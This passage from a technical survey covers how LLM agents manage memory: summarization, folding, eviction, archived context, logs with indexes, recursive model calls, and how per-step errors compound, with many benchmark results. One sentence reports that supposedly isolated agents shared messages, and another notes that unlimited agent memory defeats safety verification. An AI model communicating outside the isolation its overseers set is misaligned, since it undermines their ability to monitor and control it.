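| 30 | 21% |

After 14 rewrites, the fact is more likely to have been lost than kept. To have a 95% chance of surviving all 14, it would need about a 99.6% chance of surviving each one.

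In practice, losses from successive summaries are not independent. A fact that a model included in one summary may be more likely to appear in the next, since the model has already judged it important. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules and the tenth about 36%. If each summary had independently kept 69% of the rules in the one before it, less than 3% would have been left by the tenth. These averages combine models that omit very different numbers of rules and compact at different rates, so they don't give a survival rate for any one model.

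### Folding finished subtasks

Folding shortens the history when an agent finishes part of a task. The harness replaces all the steps of that part with the result. PENCIL's erasure rule does the same within a chain of thought.

In *HIAGENT*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an early version with GPT-4. The agent sets itself a subgoal, such as removing a flat tyre, and keeps every action and observation until it finishes the subgoal, then replaces them with a short summary that includes whether it succeeded. On five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and mixing drinks, with a limit of 30 steps, the average success rate rose from 21% to 42% and the contexts were 35% shorter. Success at changing tyres rose from 10% to 60%, but success at moving objects between rooms stayed at 50%.

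Agents that planned in subgoals but kept all the details succeeded less often, so planning in subgoals probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The folding agent could call up the full record of an earlier subgoal, for example to find out why it had failed. Without that option, its success rate fell by 10%, so the result doesn't show how well folding works when the details are permanently lost.

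A later system, Context-Folding, trains the model to open a separate context for a subtask and return only a message with the result. According to *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), the main context stays near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes more than 100,000. The message has to contain everything from the subtask that later steps will need.

### Training a model to take useful notes

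*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide what to carry forward. The agent answers questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens but never has more than 20,000 tokens in its context. It searches the book, reads short passages and can write a note at any time. When the context is full, the harness starts a new one that contains only the question, the instructions and the saved notes. In a second version, called context folding, the new context also contains everything the agent did after its latest note.

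Untrained models made little use of the notes. GPT-5.5 wrote none in 337 test questions, and the smaller Qwen model often wrote the same note several times in a row. The researchers therefore collected about 6,000 runs from the much larger model GLM-5.3, most of them successful, and had it insert notes afterwards. GLM-5.3 had access to the rest of each run, so it could identify which findings mattered later. Qwen3-8B was first trained to imitate these runs, then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and valid notes.

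The table shows accuracy on about 4,700 test questions. Backtracking means that the agent returns to an earlier note and tries again when it has little confidence in its answer.

| Qwen3-8B | One context only | With context folding | With folding and backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.6% | 32.6% | 36.9% |
| Trained by imitation | 34.4% | 46.6% | 59.1% |
| Trained by imitation and reinforcement | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.8% |

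The fully trained agent gained 8.3 points from continuing in new contexts. Training had already raised its accuracy by 29 points within a single context, so better searching and answering accounts for most of the overall improvement. Keeping the work done since the latest note made only a small difference. In a direct comparison, agents scored 66.3% when they kept it and 65.4% when they started again from the notes alone.

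Reinforcement learning without the example notes taught the model to avoid compaction almost entirely, and its accuracy with folding reached only 57.5%. The best result in the study was 74.3%, from GLM-5.3 with the whole book in its context window, at about 26 times the cost. GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1% with folding and backtracking, mainly because it rarely gave its answers in the required format. With the format corrected, it scored 57.1%.

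The agent knew the question from the start, which makes it much easier to judge what to put in a note. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the skill transfers to tasks such as programming, where new requirements can appear later.

### Matching the compression to the agent

The best amount of compression may depend on the agent. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to edit its context. This model has four billion parameters and can rewrite, merge or delete any message after each step. Their method, AdaCoM, trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on whether the agent's final answer is correct.

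The researchers trained one manager for each of four agents and tested them on 150 questions that require searching a collection of documents. They compared these managers with others that received the same training but could only summarize. All scores are averages over three runs, in percent:

| Agent | Full history | Trained summarizer | AdaCoM | Average context after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
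| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 tokens |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 18.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 tokens |

Agents that did better with their full history ended up with managers that preserved more of it. The managers for GLM and Qwen let raw tool results build up and compressed them only occasionally, while those for Kimi and DeepSeek compressed at nearly every step. Constant summarizing helped Kimi and DeepSeek a great deal but made GLM worse. Yi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity to the history and reliable reasoning.

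The evidence for this trade-off comes from only four agents and one benchmark. "Stronger" here means only a higher score without a manager, and the scores of Kimi and DeepSeek differ by about one question in 150. With its manager, Kimi did almost as well as Qwen, so its low score without one was partly due to handling its own history poorly. Without a manager, about 43% of Kimi's tool calls repeated earlier ones.

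Without being instructed to, the successful managers often kept a short list of requirements, current leads, rejected answers and searches that found nothing. An untrained manager with the same editing powers lowered the average score from 24.2% to 22.0%.

### Evicting labelled episodes

Semenov and Dorofeev avoid summaries at the moment the context fills up. Their agent labels its work as it goes. It marks each stretch of work, or episode, as either exploration or action. At the end of an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned, and at the start of an action, it names the explorations that the action relies on. When the context exceeds its budget, a program removes material without calling a model:

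1. Find the completed episodes that no remaining action relies on.
2. Choose the oldest action among them or, if there is none, the oldest exploration.
3. Strip it in stages, starting with the reasoning in explorations, then large search results, then other tool calls and their outputs, and finally the episode itself. Stop as soon as the context fits.
4. If it still doesn't fit, start again with the next episode.

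The program removes actions first because their effects, such as edits to a file, remain in the environment. It keeps an exploration at least as long as any action that relied on it. It never deletes the user's messages, so an early prohibition stays in the context. But if these messages alone exceed the budget, the method cannot shorten the context enough. The method also depends on correct labels. If the agent fails to declare that an action relies on an exploration, the program may remove the exploration too early.

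In the main test, an agent built on GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session, processing more than 80 million tokens with a budget of 80,000. Over five such sessions, it solved an average of 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had a new session.

The tasks don't depend on one another, as Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge, so an agent can solve each one without remembering the others. Starting a new session for every task, which discards the entire history, worked equally well. The result shows that a long session didn't make the agent worse at new tasks, but it doesn't test long-range memory.

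A smaller comparison ran each method once on each of three software projects, where later tasks built on earlier ones. Eviction and ordinary compaction both completed every task in two of the projects. In the third, the Linux kernel, the agent first added a new system function and then had to make its output available elsewhere. With compaction, it had to look up details of its earlier work again, whereas with eviction it still had them. Both runs had trouble with the last task, and the eviction run got stuck in a loop until a person helped. Eviction cost 23% less overall, but three projects are too few to show that it is generally better.

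Removing old text also takes extra computation. The key-value cache for each token depends on the tokens before it, so when a harness changes something early in the context, the model has to process everything after that point again. Frequent small evictions can therefore take more computation than an occasional summary. A smaller context budget lowered the cost per call, but at about 50,000 tokens, tasks took up to twice as long. The agent solved as many tasks as before, but it had to explore parts of the code again after the harness had removed what it found there.

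## Keeping memory in files, tools and the environment

Every way of shortening a history discards something, and an agent often can't tell in advance whether it will need what was discarded. If the harness instead moves old text into a file, a database or a program's variables, the agent can read it again later. This removes the limit on how much the agent can store, but the model still chooses each action based on the text currently in its window, so the agent has to find the right text and fit it there.

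### What writable storage adds

A language model with a finite window and no other storage is a finite-state machine if it always chooses the same next token after the same text. Its states are the texts that fit into the window, about $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000. It cannot do some tasks that involve more text than the window can hold, such as checking whether two arbitrary texts are identical when each is longer than the window.

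Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing model can carry out any computation that a computer can, once it has unlimited storage that it can read and write. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged. The storage is a dictionary, which keeps a value under each name. One entry contains the current instruction, another contains a position on a Turing machine's tape, and further entries contain the symbols on the tape. The system runs in a loop:

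1. The software fetches the current instruction and inserts the symbol at the current position.
2. The model reads this prompt and writes a line with a new symbol, a direction and the next instruction.
3. A simple text-matching program reads the line and updates the dictionary.
4. The loop starts again, unless the next instruction is to halt.

The instructions reproduce a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can imitate any other Turing machine. In state B, for instance, if it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and goes to state C. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model can encounter only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and every output was correct. This proves that the system imitates the machine correctly for any number of steps.

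A table with 29 rows could replace the model here. The result shows how much storage adds to a very simple controller, but it isn't evidence that language models use storage well. Even these 29 prompts took effort to get right. Some other models failed at them, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if, then, else".

When a model can use a disk, the working space for a computation no longer has to fit into the context window, and the model's owner can add storage without changing the model. Strictly speaking, a model with a disk is still a finite-state machine, because no real disk is unlimited.

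### Ways of using the storage

What an agent can compute also depends on how it may use its storage. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) models an agent's memory as a network of notes. Each note has a fixed goal and a response, and the agent sees only the note it is working on and a limited number of its neighbours. If the agent can rewrite the response of any note it reaches, it can arrange the notes in a row like the cells of a Turing machine's tape, and the system can compute anything computable.

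The agent loses this ability if it can only open subtasks, finish the latest one and return to the task that opened it, with a fixed limit on the number of subtasks per task. Its memory is then a stack, a pile of notes from which it can take only the top one. The agent can still check that a list of orders is followed by the same number of invoices, by adding a note for each order and removing one for each invoice. But if the same number of payments must come next, the pile is already empty when the payments begin, so the agent has nothing to count them against.

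Searching past notes can restore the full ability, but only if the agent's references to notes can get longer as the history grows, because a fixed finite set of references can distinguish only finitely many notes. This restriction matters little in practice, since 24 bits are enough to address any token in a store of ten million.

Researchers don't always agree on which class an agent belongs to. Viriyasuthee puts ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, among the agents with a stack. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, put it among those that can compute anything, because they assume it has a scratchpad it can freely read and rewrite. Classifying an agent therefore requires knowing what it can write to and whether it can read back what it wrote, not just which design it uses.

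Koohestani and colleagues also point out a disadvantage of unlimited storage. If an agent has a fixed, finite set of states, software can check whether it could ever reach an unsafe one. No procedure can do this for every agent with unlimited read-write memory, or even determine whether each of them will eventually stop. It may still be possible to prove something about a particular agent. For example, if a harness gives an agent no way to write to a database, the agent cannot change the database through that harness, whatever its notes contain.

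Like a single agent, a group of finite-state agents is a finite-state machine, but it can compute anything computable if its members share unlimited storage. Anyone who wants to isolate agents has to consider every place that one can write to and another can read. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had shared messages in July.

### Traces in the environment

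An agent can also use its surroundings as memory, without a file or database. Suppose a robot has to clean ten rooms in an unpredictable order. It needs ten bits to remember which rooms it has finished. But if all the doors start open, and the robot closes the door of each room it finishes, it can see which rooms are done and doesn't need to store those bits, as long as the doors stay as it leaves them.

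Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a definition of such traces. An observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if seeing $o$ guarantees that the agent saw $o'$ at some earlier time:

$$O_t = o \;\Rightarrow\; O_{t'} = o' \ \text{ for some } t' < t.$$

Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she knows she has seen it unfolded before.

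They then prove that an artifact makes part of the history redundant. If a history $H$ has $m$ observations, with $m > 1$, and contains at least one artifact, there is a shorter sequence $H'$ with $m - 1$ observations such that

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

The shorter sequence contains just as much information about the next observation as the full history. If the history contains several artifacts of different earlier observations, the agent can leave out more observations. The theorem is about the number of observations in a record, so it doesn't show how many memory states an agent saves. It also requires an artifact to make the earlier observation certain. If the wind sometimes closes a door, a closed door is no longer an artifact of a cleaned room, although it is still good evidence that the room was cleaned.

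Martin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents that learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had a faint pattern of random dots, and in some versions a path was also visible. The simplest agents calculated the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels they could see, with 16 to 576 weights per action. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and counted the environment as external memory if an agent that could see a path earned at least as much reward as one with more weights and no path.

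An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path to the goal earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no visible path. The larger agent was a weak baseline, however, because agents of this kind needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal without a path. Some agents with small neural networks also earned more with a visible path than larger ones did without it.

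This result may have little to do with memory. The researchers measured capacity in weights, which hold what an agent has learned over many attempts. Every agent in the study chooses its actions from its current observation alone, so it has a single memory state with or without a path. The path therefore reduces how much the agent has to learn about the grid, but not how much it has to remember from earlier in the same attempt. The number of weights also determined how much the simplest agents could see. An agent with 16 weights saw 4 by 4 pixels, and one with 64 saw 8 by 8.

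A shortest path drawn by the researchers gives the agent the solution to a task it has not yet solved, so it can't be a record of the agent's own past. Martin and colleagues partly address this problem by testing other markings. Random paths also helped, which shows that the agents did not simply follow a route to the goal. Geometric landmarks helped too, although they don't record anyone's movements. An agent with 256 weights and landmarks did at least as well as one with 400 weights and no landmarks. Visible markings may help partly because they make places easier to tell apart.

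The experiment that came closest to testing memory used a trail that appeared wherever the agent had been and slowly faded. Agents earned higher rewards with the trail at nearly every capacity, but the test for external memory was significant only at 256 weights, so this is weak evidence that agents can benefit from traces they leave themselves. The robot arm that put heavier objects down differently is a clearer example of an agent leaving information about the past in its environment, but nobody tested whether the arm used that information.

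### Moving text between the window and a store

Operating systems move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk, and some harnesses similarly move parts of an agent's context in and out of storage. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, a system that lets the agent decide what to move. VISTA divides the context into numbered blocks, such as a message or a tool's output. After each tool result, the harness shows the agent a "dashboard" that lists each block's length in tokens, how recent it is and whether it has been archived, along with how much room is left in the context.

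To free space, the agent selects some blocks and writes a short summary of them. The harness saves their exact text in a file and replaces them with the summary and the file's location. If the agent needs the text again, it can open the file like any other and read just the part it needs. When the context is over its limit, the harness disables all tools except those for freeing space until the agent has made room.

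Xu and colleagues prove that being able to get the exact text back can be essential. Suppose an agent sees $N$ blocks of $k$ random bits each, can keep only $B$ bits, and later has to reproduce one randomly chosen block exactly. Without an archive, its chance of success is at most

$$\frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}.$$

An agent with room for 100,000 bits can hold about 20% of a set of 50 blocks of 10,000 bits each. With an archive, the agent always succeeds if the instructions, the list of locations and one block fit into the window together.

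A second theorem concerns the dashboard. Suppose a context contains 1,000 blocks, including one that is no longer useful and takes up as much space as ten others, and the agent has to free that much space. If it knows the blocks' lengths, it archives the long one and loses nothing. If it doesn't know the lengths and picks blocks at random, it will usually archive ten useful blocks first and have to fetch them again later. Real models can see the text, so they have some idea of its length, but they estimate it poorly. Without the dashboard, four models typically misjudged the total length of their context by 43% to 84%.

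The researchers tested VISTA with Gemini 3 Flash on LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks that use tools such as email and spreadsheets. They also tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require searching a collection of documents.

| Method | LOCA-Bench tasks solved (of 75) | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (ReAct) | 17 | 39.3% |
| Automatic archive, agent can read it | 33 | 45.3% |
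| VISTA without the dashboard | 28 | 50.0% |
| VISTA without reading the archive | 34 | 43.3% |
| VISTA | 38 | 58.0% |

Reading the archive mattered much more on BrowseComp-Plus than on LOCA-Bench, where the agent solved only four fewer tasks without this option. In some LOCA-Bench runs, the agent archived text and solved a task that the ordinary agent had failed. In about half of these runs it never read the archive, so moving text there was apparently enough. The lead of five tasks over automatic archiving could also be due to chance.

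The dashboard led the agent to archive text less often and read it back more often. Over the 75 tasks, the agent archived text 69 times and read it back 105 times with a dashboard, compared with 255 and 57 times without one. Managing the context also helped on GAIA, a set of shorter tasks, where VISTA solved 73.3% and the ordinary agent solved 61.2%. Claude Code, which has its own way of managing context, solved 73.9%.

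### A complete log with an index

An agent can also keep everything. Scroll, described by Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, saves every message, tool call and result in a log that the agent can read but not alter. Each entry has a permanent number. When the context exceeds its budget, the harness shortens it in this order:

1. It keeps the current turn, the latest messages and the newest tool results.
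2. It replaces older tool results with their numbers in the log.
3. If the context is still too long, it removes whole stretches of the conversation and leaves a headline for each, with the numbers of the entries it covers.
4. As headlines accumulate, it merges older ones into shorter entries that cover longer stretches.

The model writes these headlines while it works, so it doesn't need to write a separate summary. Each headline contains the task, what the agent has established and what it plans to do next. Merging keeps the index small. If each level holds up to ten entries, the index needs about six levels, or on the order of 60 entries, to cover a million removals.

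To look something up, the model writes a short Python program. The program can find log entries by keyword or by their numbers in the index, then load the original entries and calculate with them. Only what it prints enters the context. In one example, an agent planning a trip stores long lists of flights and driving routes in variables and searches the log for the user's preferences, which are economy seats and roads without tolls. The program then filters both lists and prints the cheapest suitable flight and the fastest suitable route, so the model doesn't have to read the full lists.

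Lin and colleagues tested Scroll with Qwen3.8-Max on BEAM, which asks questions about conversations of up to ten million tokens. On the ten-million-token conversations, Scroll scored 73.1 out of 100 and used about 105,000 tokens of input for a typical question, or 1% of the conversation. The best published score for another system was 68.0, but that system used a different model, so the difference may not come from the memory.

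Comparisons within the study show more about which parts matter. When the researchers replaced the original log with summaries, the score fell to 19.9. Removing the persistent Python session lowered the full system's score by 7.3 points, and removing only the index lowered it by 1.8. The index helped most with questions about a user's preferences, raising the score from 74.9 to 89.1.

The log seems to matter less when an agent is working on a task than when it answers questions about the past. On the longest LOCA-Bench tasks, Scroll solved 86.7%. An agent that also handled tools through Python, but without Scroll, solved 85.3%, one task fewer out of 75. Agents that relied on summaries or an ordinary search tool solved about two thirds. Most of Scroll's advantage over them probably came from keeping bulky results in variables.

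The method also requires a model that programs well. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 88.8% with Scroll on LongMemEval, a test with shorter conversations, compared with 94.8% for Qwen3.8-Max. But the smaller model solved only 22.7% of the longest LOCA-Bench tasks.

### Calling a model on parts of a text

Programs can also call a language model on pieces of the stored text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the entire prompt in a variable and show the main model only its length, a short extract and instructions for reading the rest. The main model writes code that splits the text into pieces, and this code can call a model on each piece and store the results in other variables. After each step, the main model sees only a short part of what the code printed. It stores its final answer in a variable, which the software returns, so the answer, like the prompt,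 can be longer than the context window.

Unlike an agent that delegates tasks one at a time, the model makes its calls inside a program. To have 5,000 entries classified, it writes a loop of a few lines instead of 5,000 separate requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. In their version of BrowseComp-Plus, the answer depends on a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG asks questions that require classifying nearly every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. The scores are percentages, and both missing and wrong pairs lower the OOLONG-Pairs score.

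| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the text in its window | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Text in a variable, no model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in a variable, with model calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

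An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did as well as the recursive method at finding a few relevant documents. The recursive method's model calls made more difference when the answer depended on every entry. OOLONG-Pairs shows most clearly that window size isn't the only obstacle. Its texts take up only about an eighth of GPT-5's 272,000-token window, yet GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read them directly. Compaction was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers used the much smaller GPT-5-nano for the summaries to save money.

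A called model can also store its text in a variable and make further calls. With three levels of calls, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0. But Qwen3-Coder-480B's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. It often made syntax errors, and more levels gave it more opportunities to make them.

### Knowing what to look up

In all these systems, the agent has to realise that it needs something before it can look it up. Scroll's lowest score on BEAM was 21.9, on questions that combine facts from several conversations. Three other systems scored between 9.6 and 26.1 on the same questions. Lin and colleagues found that the log held the relevant entries and the agent could have retrieved them, but its searches were too narrow and missed some. To count the restaurants a user has visited, for instance, an agent might search for "restaurant" and miss a message about dinner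 at a friend's new bistro.

Answering questions from stored text gets harder as the text grows. When the conversations in LongMemEval grew from about 115,000 tokens to 1.5 million, Scroll's accuracy on questions about several conversations fell from 88.0% to 81.2%. It still correctly answered every question about something the assistant had said in a single conversation.

An index makes the agent aware of events it might not think to search for, but like any summary, it has to leave out details. This is a particular problem for standing instructions, because an agent that has forgotten a ban on changing the production database, for example, has no reason to search for one before it makes a change. A fixed rule that the agent or harness always reads the same permissions file before writing to the database can solve this. The agent then only has to know where to look, and its permanent instructions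 can include the location.

### Outdated and wrong entries

A search may also return outdated information. If a user has moved, the old and new addresses match the question "Where does the user live?" equally well. *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes memory systems that search only by similarity of meaning because they can return entries from a different time.

HORMA, a system by Hsu and colleagues, organizes memory in folders and text files. One model saves the original record of each step in a dated folder and writes short notes that link back to it. A smaller model, trained to find relevant passages, goes through the folders with ordinary commands for listing, searching and displaying files. To improve the notes, they look for tasks that an agent solves with its full history but fails with the notes, which show what the notes left out. On two sets of questions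 about long conversations, HORMA used at most 22% of the tokens used by competing methods.

An agent that keeps old entries alongside new ones can work out which is current. Scroll did well on BEAM's questions about facts that had changed, scoring 92.5, because its log contains both versions in order. But the latest entry is not always the one that counts. In the access logs where offices have different ranks, an agent has to apply the rules as well as keep a complete log.

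A stored copy can become outdated too. A note that "all tests pass" may have been true yesterday, but someone may have changed the code since. An exact copy may also be incomplete. Xu and colleagues point out that if a tool returned only the first page of its results, the archive preserves only that page.

A wrong entry can do lasting damage, since an agent may rely on its own mistaken note for weeks. A link to the original record at least lets the agent check the note. When several agents write to the same file, even correct updates can produce a wrong entry. Suppose a file says that five machines are in use, and two agents each start another one. If both read the file before either has changed it, both write "six", although seven machines are running. The results of Koohestani and colleagues on shared memory assume that only one agent at a time can read and update an entry, which prevents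 this error.

### Reading and comparing everything

Ordinary software can process a very large store of data if a simple rule describes what to look for. For example, it can count how many of a billion lines contain a certain error code without a language model reading any of them. But if the task is to count impolite complaints, a model has to read every complaint, so all of that text has to pass through a context window.

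*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives typical limits for a recursive system. According to the main model's prompt, each call can take about 500,000 characters, and the software cuts off printed output after about 20,000.

Suppose an agent has ten million tokens in storage and reads them in parts of 500,000. One pass through everything takes 20 requests. That is enough if the agent can deal with each part separately, for instance to count complaints and add up the totals. Now suppose it has to find two contracts that contradict each other, and they could be anywhere in the store. Some request then has to bring together the two parts that contain them. There are

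$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

pairs of parts. Each pair takes up a million tokens, so the agent reads 190 million tokens in total, 19 times as much as in a single pass. If the contradiction only appears when three contracts are compared, there are 1,140 combinations of three parts, and each takes up 1.5 million tokens.

An agent can split a store of $S$ tokens into parts half as long as its window of $W$ tokens, then compare every pair of parts by reading two at a time. This takes about $2S^2/W$ tokens of reading, so doubling the window halves the reading, while doubling the store quadruples it.

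An agent can often avoid most of this work by extracting the relevant facts first. If it reads each contract once and records the parties, dates and amounts in a table, a program can then compare all the pairs using almost no compute. The recursive models did something similar on OOLONG-Pairs, classifying the entries first and then using a program to form the pairs. This works only if the agent knows which facts to extract. If two contracts conflict because of an unusual clause that the table leaves out, the comparison will miss the conflict.

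On BrowseComp-Plus, the recursive method with GPT-5 cost an average of $0.99 per question, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. It cost less because the model searched for promising documents and ignored the rest. But some runs on the benchmarks cost far more than the typical run because the model had difficulty finding an answer. Zhang and colleagues mention rapid growth in the number of calls as an unsolved problem.

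### Memory that people can read

People can also read notes and logs, whereas the numbers in a key-value cache or a recurrent network's state are much harder to read. A user can open the file and correct a mistake before the agent acts on it. With an unalterable log like Scroll's, an investigator can also compare the agent's notes with what happened. Written memory lasts beyond the session, so a new session or a different model can continue the work, but errors and private information last just as long. The files don't contain everything that influences the agent, since its weights and current context also affect its choices.

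## Testing whether memory is what stops an agent

An agent's logs show what it did, but often not why it went wrong. Suppose an agent has to convert 400 customer records to a new format. At the start, the user mentions that the old records put the day before the month. In record 310, the agent swaps the two. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The agent lost information, because a summary left out the user's remark.
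- It made a random slip. The remark was still in its context, but 400 records gave it 400 chances to make an error.
- It planned badly, choosing a conversion tool that expects the month first.
- Its own earlier mistakes misled it. It got record 290 wrong and then followed that example.

When an agent gets dates wrong in a long series of records, the pattern of errors can suggest the cause. Errors from lost information begin after a compaction, while random slips are scattered. A bad plan causes errors from the first record on, and an agent that copies its own mistakes produces a run of errors after the first one. These patterns are hard to tell apart in real tasks, because a longer task brings more text, more steps and more past mistakes. Researchers therefore try to vary one of these three factors while keeping the other two fixed.

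### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent performs each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair an error. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out, this chance falls to a given level $s$ after about

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. The table gives the number of steps for three levels:

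| Accuracy per step | 50% chance of no error | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 51 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 513 steps |

Errors on individual steps limit even an agent with unlimited memory. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish an agent that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

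The limit is much looser if the agent can repair its errors. An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time. MAKER used the same principle when it voted on each move of the Tower of Hanoi.

Researchers can also check two predictions of the formula. Doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time should succeed a quarter of the time on a task twice as long. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time should be about 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, whatever its accuracy per step.

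### What each kind of experiment can show

Researchers have four main ways to separate memory from the other explanations:

| What the researchers change | What an improvement suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the memory budget | The smaller budget lost something the agent needed | Chance, if there are few runs |
| They supply the task state | The agent had failed to retain the state or work it out | The prompt is shorter and clearer |
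| They supply the plan | The agent had planned badly | The plan also reminds the agent of its goal |
| The harness, with the same model | The old harness held the model back | New tools, prompts or formats |

It is hard to change only the memory budget, though that seems like the most direct test. In the grid experiments of Martin and colleagues, for example, the simplest agents with more weights also saw more of their surroundings. A larger context also gives a language model more irrelevant text to deal with and more of its own mistakes to copy. So even if more memory doesn't help, the agent may still have lost something it needed.

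Supplying the task state avoids some of these problems. Guo and Guo did this with their access logs, and the models' accuracy rose sharply. An agent that still fails when given the correct state or a correct plan must have another problem. These failures can be more informative than an improvement, since a change may help for several reasons.

### Carrying out a plan that the researchers supply

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model its plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words, supplied one per turn. At each turn, the model looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. The task also requires very little memory, because the total is all the model needs from earlier turns. After 100 turns, the total lies between −9,900 and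 9,900, so it fits into 15 bits.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

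Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not predict. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes, the growing length of the context and the build-up of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, they rewrote the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, any decline by turn 100 had to come from the longer context. They then made a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong and measured how much further accuracy fell.

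Both causes mattered. Longer contexts lowered the accuracy of the smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct. Wrong answers in the history lowered the accuracy of these large models too. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

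Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which did equally well at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the context helped models that didn't reason. An experimenter who varied only the memory budget could easily have misread that improvement as a sign that the task needed no memory.

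Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six without written reasoning. These are the results for four models that did reason, with the accuracy per step that the formula implies:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
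| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step separates GPT-5 from Claude 4 Sonnet, but GPT-5 completed five times as many steps.

The experiment shows that models can fail at a long task even when they have the plan, the knowledge and all the information they need. Sinha and colleagues think this also explains the failures at the Tower of Hanoi, where the models followed the right plan for many moves before they went wrong. But adding numbers is an unusually simple task. A model can add a list in any order, or in parallel, which it could not do with a series of room swaps. All the information also stayed in the context, so the experiment cannot show how often agents fail because they have lost information.

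### A vending machine and a full window

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents in a setting where they do lose information. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders products by email, sets prices, and has an assistant agent restock the machine. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store unlimited notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens.

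Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 in money and stock on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs in which it stopped managing the business properly.

Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents broke down when their window became full. They compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the window filled up. These are five of the nine models:

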